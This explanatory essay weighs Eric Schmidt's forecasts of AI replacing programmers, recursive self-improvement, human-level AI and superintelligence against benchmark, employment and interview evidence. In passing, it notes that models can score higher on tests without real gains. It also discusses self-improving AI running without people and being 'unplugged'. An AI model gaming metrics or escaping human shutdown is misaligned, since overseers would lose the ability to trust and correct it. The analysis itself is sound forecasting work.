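AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In January 2026 Anthropic told Fortune that AI wrote between 70 and 90 percent of its code. These companies sell coding tools and have strong reasons to use them heavily, so their figures are probably well above an ordinary employer's. The share of code written by AI is also weak evidence about jobs. If AI writes 90 percent of a company's code and the company produces ten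 times as much code, its programmers still write as much as before.

The length of the tasks that AI can finish is a better guide. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published three weeks before the hearing, METR put that length at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached about seven hours by December 2026. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so progress has been at least as fast as the trend.

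However, a programmer who finished only half of the assigned work would not keep the job for long. METR's tasks also mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much of a programmer's job is finding out what somebody wants. The same difficulty came up in mathematics in September 2026, when OpenAI released a proof about the equations of fluid motion. According to Liu, a large swarm of AI agents had produced about 230,000 lines of Lean code to certify it. A checker could confirm that the code proved the formal statement, but not that this statement faithfully captured the informal one, which critics disputed.

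Only employment data directly tests whether AI is replacing workers, and it shows a much smaller effect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while older developers had not seen the same decline. Their August 2026 study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

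That is a serious gap for people starting their careers, and it fits the idea that AI does the simple work companies used to give beginners. But the 2026 figure covers all the most exposed jobs, not only programming, and growth in other jobs can widen the gap even if these jobs don't shrink. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole fall among young developers. Even if it did, companies that hire fewer beginners have not replaced the programmers they already employ.

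In another talk in April 2025, Schmidt said the industry believed that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. That did not happen. The forecast he gave Congress has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong in the same way. Any fall in programmers' employment would support it, and the disappearance of the profession would prove it right. But if millions of programmers were still at work in 2050, Schmidt could say that AI would replace them later.

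A scorer could add a date and a threshold, such as a halving in the number of American software developers by April 2035, but that would be the scorer's forecast, not Schmidt's. His word "traditional" makes the claim even harder to test. A programmer who used to write code and now directs AI agents is arguably no longer a traditional programmer, so Schmidt could count that person as replaced even though they still have the same job.

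## Testing the forecasts of self-improving AI, AGI and superintelligence

Schmidt's written statement gives no date for AI that advances without human help, so the evidence can only show how much AI has advanced that way so far. He gave dates for human-level AI and superintelligence in his spoken forecasts, but those dates are still years away.

### How recursive self-learning would work

Schmidt used "recursive self-learning" to mean a cycle in which a system generates its own data, such as attempted proofs or programs, checks it, and trains on the results. The improved system then generates better data, and the cycle repeats. People would no longer have to supply examples, so the system could advance "relying only on electricity".

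A narrow form of self-improving AI has existed for years. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules of a board game such as Go, played against itself, and learned from which side won. In a March 2026 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt mentioned it as a system that teaches itself. Go suits this method well because a program can play endless games and the rules determine who won each one.

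The written statement goes much further, describing a system that would direct its own research, work out what code it needed, write that code and improve it. Combined with models that are good at ordinary language, such a system could help make discoveries in physics and economics. The claim about discoveries is the weakest step in the argument, because physicists and economists, unlike mathematicians, have to observe the world. A system might prove theorems that physicists find useful, but it could not learn which physical theory is true from data it had generated itself.

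"Only electricity" also leaves out the chips. In the 2026 interview, Schmidt put the hardware, software and buildings for one gigawatt of computing at about $50 billion. He has since changed his mind about which input is scarcest. Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, reported that Schmidt saw electricity as the natural limit, but in *The Future of Technology and AI*, a talk posted in May 2026, Schmidt said the real constraint was money.

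AlphaZero got better at Go but did not design an improved version of itself. Recursive self-improvement is a broader loop, in which AI does the work that makes the next AI better. That work includes inventing training methods, writing the code for them and running experiments.

### The "San Francisco consensus"

Schmidt gave dates more readily in a talk at the AI+ Biotechnology Summit, held the same week as the hearing. His own organisation, SCSP, released the talk a week later as *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* (2025). He said that "within three to five years we will have what is called general intelligence", according to *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, an unofficial transcript that matches the talk. He called this belief the San Francisco consensus because, he said, everyone who held it was in San Francisco, and he joked that there might be something in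 the water.

Schmidt's essay *The San Francisco Consensus* describes three beliefs shared by most of the people leading AI development. They think making models bigger will keep producing rapid progress. They expect the results much sooner than people had assumed, and many expect superintelligence in two to five years. They are also confident that AI that can outperform people at many tasks will bring enormous benefits.

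At the summit, Schmidt said recursive self-improvement had already begun. OpenAI and Anthropic were reporting that computers wrote 10 to 20 percent of the code in their research programmes, and he said this was what the term meant. Benzinga reported that the labs would reach 20 percent by 2027, but in the transcript Schmidt gives it as a current figure. Benzinga's headline also mentioned superintelligence in six years, which would mean 2031.

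These dates should not be attributed to the testimony, where Schmidt said the short timetable came from "some people". The talk shows that he took it seriously that week, but he also laughed at it a little, and it is hard to tell how far "we will have" was his own forecast.

### Did Schmidt change his mind?

Schmidt was already repeating other people's timetables before the hearing. In a talk at Harvard, he said he would "parrot" Sam, meaning Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then said AGI would come in the next few years. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the talk.

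After the hearing, Schmidt began to give longer timelines of his own. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2025, he said that many people building AI expected it to transform the world in about three years, but that he expected it to take about six, according to RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*. *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (2025), a blog report of the same talk, gives the same two estimates and describes recursive self-improvement as the critical threshold.

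In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu, a technology researcher who works with him, wrote in the New York Times that it was uncertain how soon anyone could achieve AGI. They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public and distracting companies from making good use of the AI they already had. Their argument is mostly about priorities and is compatible with expecting AGI in six years, although it sounds like a retreat from Schmidt's position in April.

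Schmidt was more specific at Harvard on 1 December 2025. He said people in San Francisco would predict recursive self-improvement in two years, and The Sociable quotes him as adding, "I double that to four years". The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reports that he defined recursive self-improvement as AI "learning on its own" and said, "This is not true today."

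By March 2026 Schmidt had spent a week reviewing research on AI self-improvement. He told Diamandis that laboratory tests suggested it would work, but only in limited cases that were "kind of demos", and that scientists disagreed on the right approach.

| Occasion | What he was dating | Other people's estimate | His own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| House hearing, April 2025 | Human-level AI | 3 to 4 years | None |
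| AI+ Biotechnology Summit, April 2025 | AI as smart as the smartest people | 3 to 5 years | Not clearly separate |
| RAISE Summit, July 2025 | A world transformed by AI | About 3 years | About 6 years |
| Harvard, December 2025 | Recursive self-improvement | 2 years | 4 years |
| Interview with Diamandis, March 2026 | Self-improvement leading to superintelligence | 2 to 3 years | None; "not happening yet" |

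Schmidt said in April 2025 that recursive self-improvement was under way and in December that it was four years off, mostly because he had changed what he meant by it. In April he meant AI writing some of a laboratory's code, and in December he meant AI learning without being told to. His expectations about the technology changed much less. He still thought it was coming soon, but he had started to double the timelines predicted in San Francisco. If he had doubled the estimate he gave Congress, he would have predicted human-level AI between 2031 and 2033.

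The Harvard forecast is also easier to test than anything Schmidt told the committee about self-improvement, because it was his own and has a deadline of 1 December 2029.

### How far the loop has got

Several stages separate a chatbot that suggests a line of code from a laboratory that runs itself, and each needs its own evidence.

| Stage | What would show it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
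| AI helps write research code | Laboratories' records of who or what wrote their code | Reached |
| AI carries out research tasks | Finished work that meets a researcher's standard | Partly reached |
| AI measurably speeds up progress | Faster progress with AI than without it, using the same chips | Plausible but poorly measured |
| The loop runs without people | A system that sets its own research questions and builds a better successor | Not shown |

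**Writing research code.** In April 2025, Schmidt put AI's share of this work at 10 to 20 percent, and AI now writes most of the leading companies' code. This share is a poor guide to the speed of research. Suppose that writing code takes up half the time of a research project. If AI writes a fifth of the code instantly, the project takes 10 percent less time. Even if AI writes all of it instantly, the project still takes half as long as before, because researchers have to decide what to test, wait for experiments to run and work out what the results mean.

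**Carrying out research tasks.** AI has clearly reached this stage in mathematics, where it has produced important proofs. Other research is harder to hand over to AI because there is often no quick way to tell whether the work is right. Schmidt told Diamandis that protein folding had suited DeepMind's AI because the problem had a defined endpoint. He said AI needs a test of that kind because it does not yet have common sense.

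The lack of a good test is a bigger problem in a self-improvement loop, because a system that can't recognise better work will train on worse work and carry the mistakes into the next round. A proof checker solves this problem in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a research report has found the right thing.

**Speeding up progress.** This stage matters most for Schmidt's argument, and its evidence is the hardest to interpret. The length of the software tasks that models can finish has grown at least as fast as METR's earlier trend predicted. But AI companies have also bought far more chips and hired more researchers, and either could explain faster progress. To isolate the effect of AI, a laboratory would need to compare similar projects done with and without it, using the same amount of computing power.

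Asking researchers how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. Afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed.

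Schmidt gave Diamandis a demanding test of whether an AI system can run without people. A person would tell the system to start, learn everything, discover things and report what it had learned. In March 2026, he said, "That query doesn't work yet." No laboratory had publicly shown a system that could do it by December.

The closest example Schmidt described was a programmer at a start-up he is involved with. The programmer writes a specification and a test that the finished program has to pass, starts the AI at seven in the evening, and goes to bed. The AI finishes at about four in the morning. It works unsupervised for about nine hours, but a person has chosen the goal and decided what counts as success.

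### Would a million AI researchers help?

Schmidt has explained why people in San Francisco expect superintelligence so soon. In his account, a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers builds an AI agent that can do their job. It can then run as many copies as its electricity allows, perhaps a million, and the copies need no housing, pay or personnel department. They make AI better, the better AI does better research, and progress becomes very steep. At the hearing, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, he had told Rep. Randy Weber of Texas that this would matter in a race with China because a rival six months behind would find it almost impossible to catch up if innovation were rising nearly vertically.

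The argument depends on whether a million copies would do a million different useful things. Copies may well repeat one another's work, and they would have to share the chips they needed for experiments. But most of the attempts can fail without doing much harm if there is an easy and reliable way to find the good ones, as there is in mathematics. For AI research, Schmidt pointed to companies' clear metrics for progress, but a model can score higher on a test without becoming more capable in general.

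The San Francisco timetable is more convincing for narrow improvements that a computer can measure, such as making training code run faster, than for new ideas about how to build AI. Many small improvements could still add up to a large one, but nobody has shown how large.

People might also stop the loop before it gets that far. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) quotes him as saying that at that point "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". At Harvard a year later, he said that somebody would have to decide when AI had gone too far. If a government or company did switch such a system off, his forecast could fail even if he was right about the technology.

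### Human-level AI by April 2029

This forecast, which Schmidt attributed to other people, was for three to four years after the hearing, or April 2028 to April 2029, so at least 16 months remain. Whether it comes true will depend heavily on the definition of "human-level", and Schmidt has used several.

The written statement defines AGI as having "human-level cognitive abilities" but does not specify which humans or which abilities. Its "key marker" of the shift to AGI is AI producing knowledge from its own findings instead of recombining what people have written. The mathematical proofs of 2026 arguably meet that criterion. At the biotechnology summit the same week, Schmidt set a far higher standard, that AGI be as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician. In *How the U.S. Can Lead*, an essay for Time, Schmidt (2025) wrote of systems that could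 "equal or surpass human cognition", which could also describe superintelligence.

A fair standard would fall between these extremes, such as AI that can do most mental work about as well as a competent professional. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the better measures of that. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

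That first score is too old to show what the models of December 2026 can do. The index also covers only part of what people do at work. Freelance projects come with a brief and a clear end, while employees often have to find out what needs doing, persuade colleagues and deal with the results for years.

Schmidt did not think anyone had built human-level AI by March 2026. He told Diamandis that it was easy to convince yourself that completely human-like agents would arrive within a year or two, but added, "We don't have the science for that yet." His doubt covered 2027 and early 2028, so it doesn't rule out the dates he gave Congress.

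### Superintelligence by 2035

The deadline for the industry's forecast of superintelligence, which Schmidt shared, is April 2035. Whether it comes true also depends on how superintelligence is defined. AI already surpasses every human at Go, so "higher than of humans" has to mean more than superiority at one task. Schmidt was more specific when Guthrie questioned him, describing a partner for humans that was smarter than all of them put together.

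The date Schmidt gave Congress was cautious by the standards of San Francisco's AI industry. The timetable he described to Diamandis in March 2026 puts the arrival of superintelligence between March 2028 and March 2029. If it has not arrived by then, that timetable will be wrong, but the forecast to Congress will still have six years to run.

The dates Schmidt gave Congress put superintelligence six to seven years after human-level AI. The argument about a million AI researchers implies a much shorter gap, because the AI copies would start improving AI as soon as they could do a researcher's job. If that argument is right, superintelligence could still come by 2035 even if human-level AI arrived several years late.

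Both timetables depend on AI continuing to improve as companies add computing power. Schmidt told Diamandis that this improvement must have a limit, but that he had seen no sign of it yet. The lack of a sign is a reason to expect more progress in the next few years, but it can't show that progress will continue until 2035.
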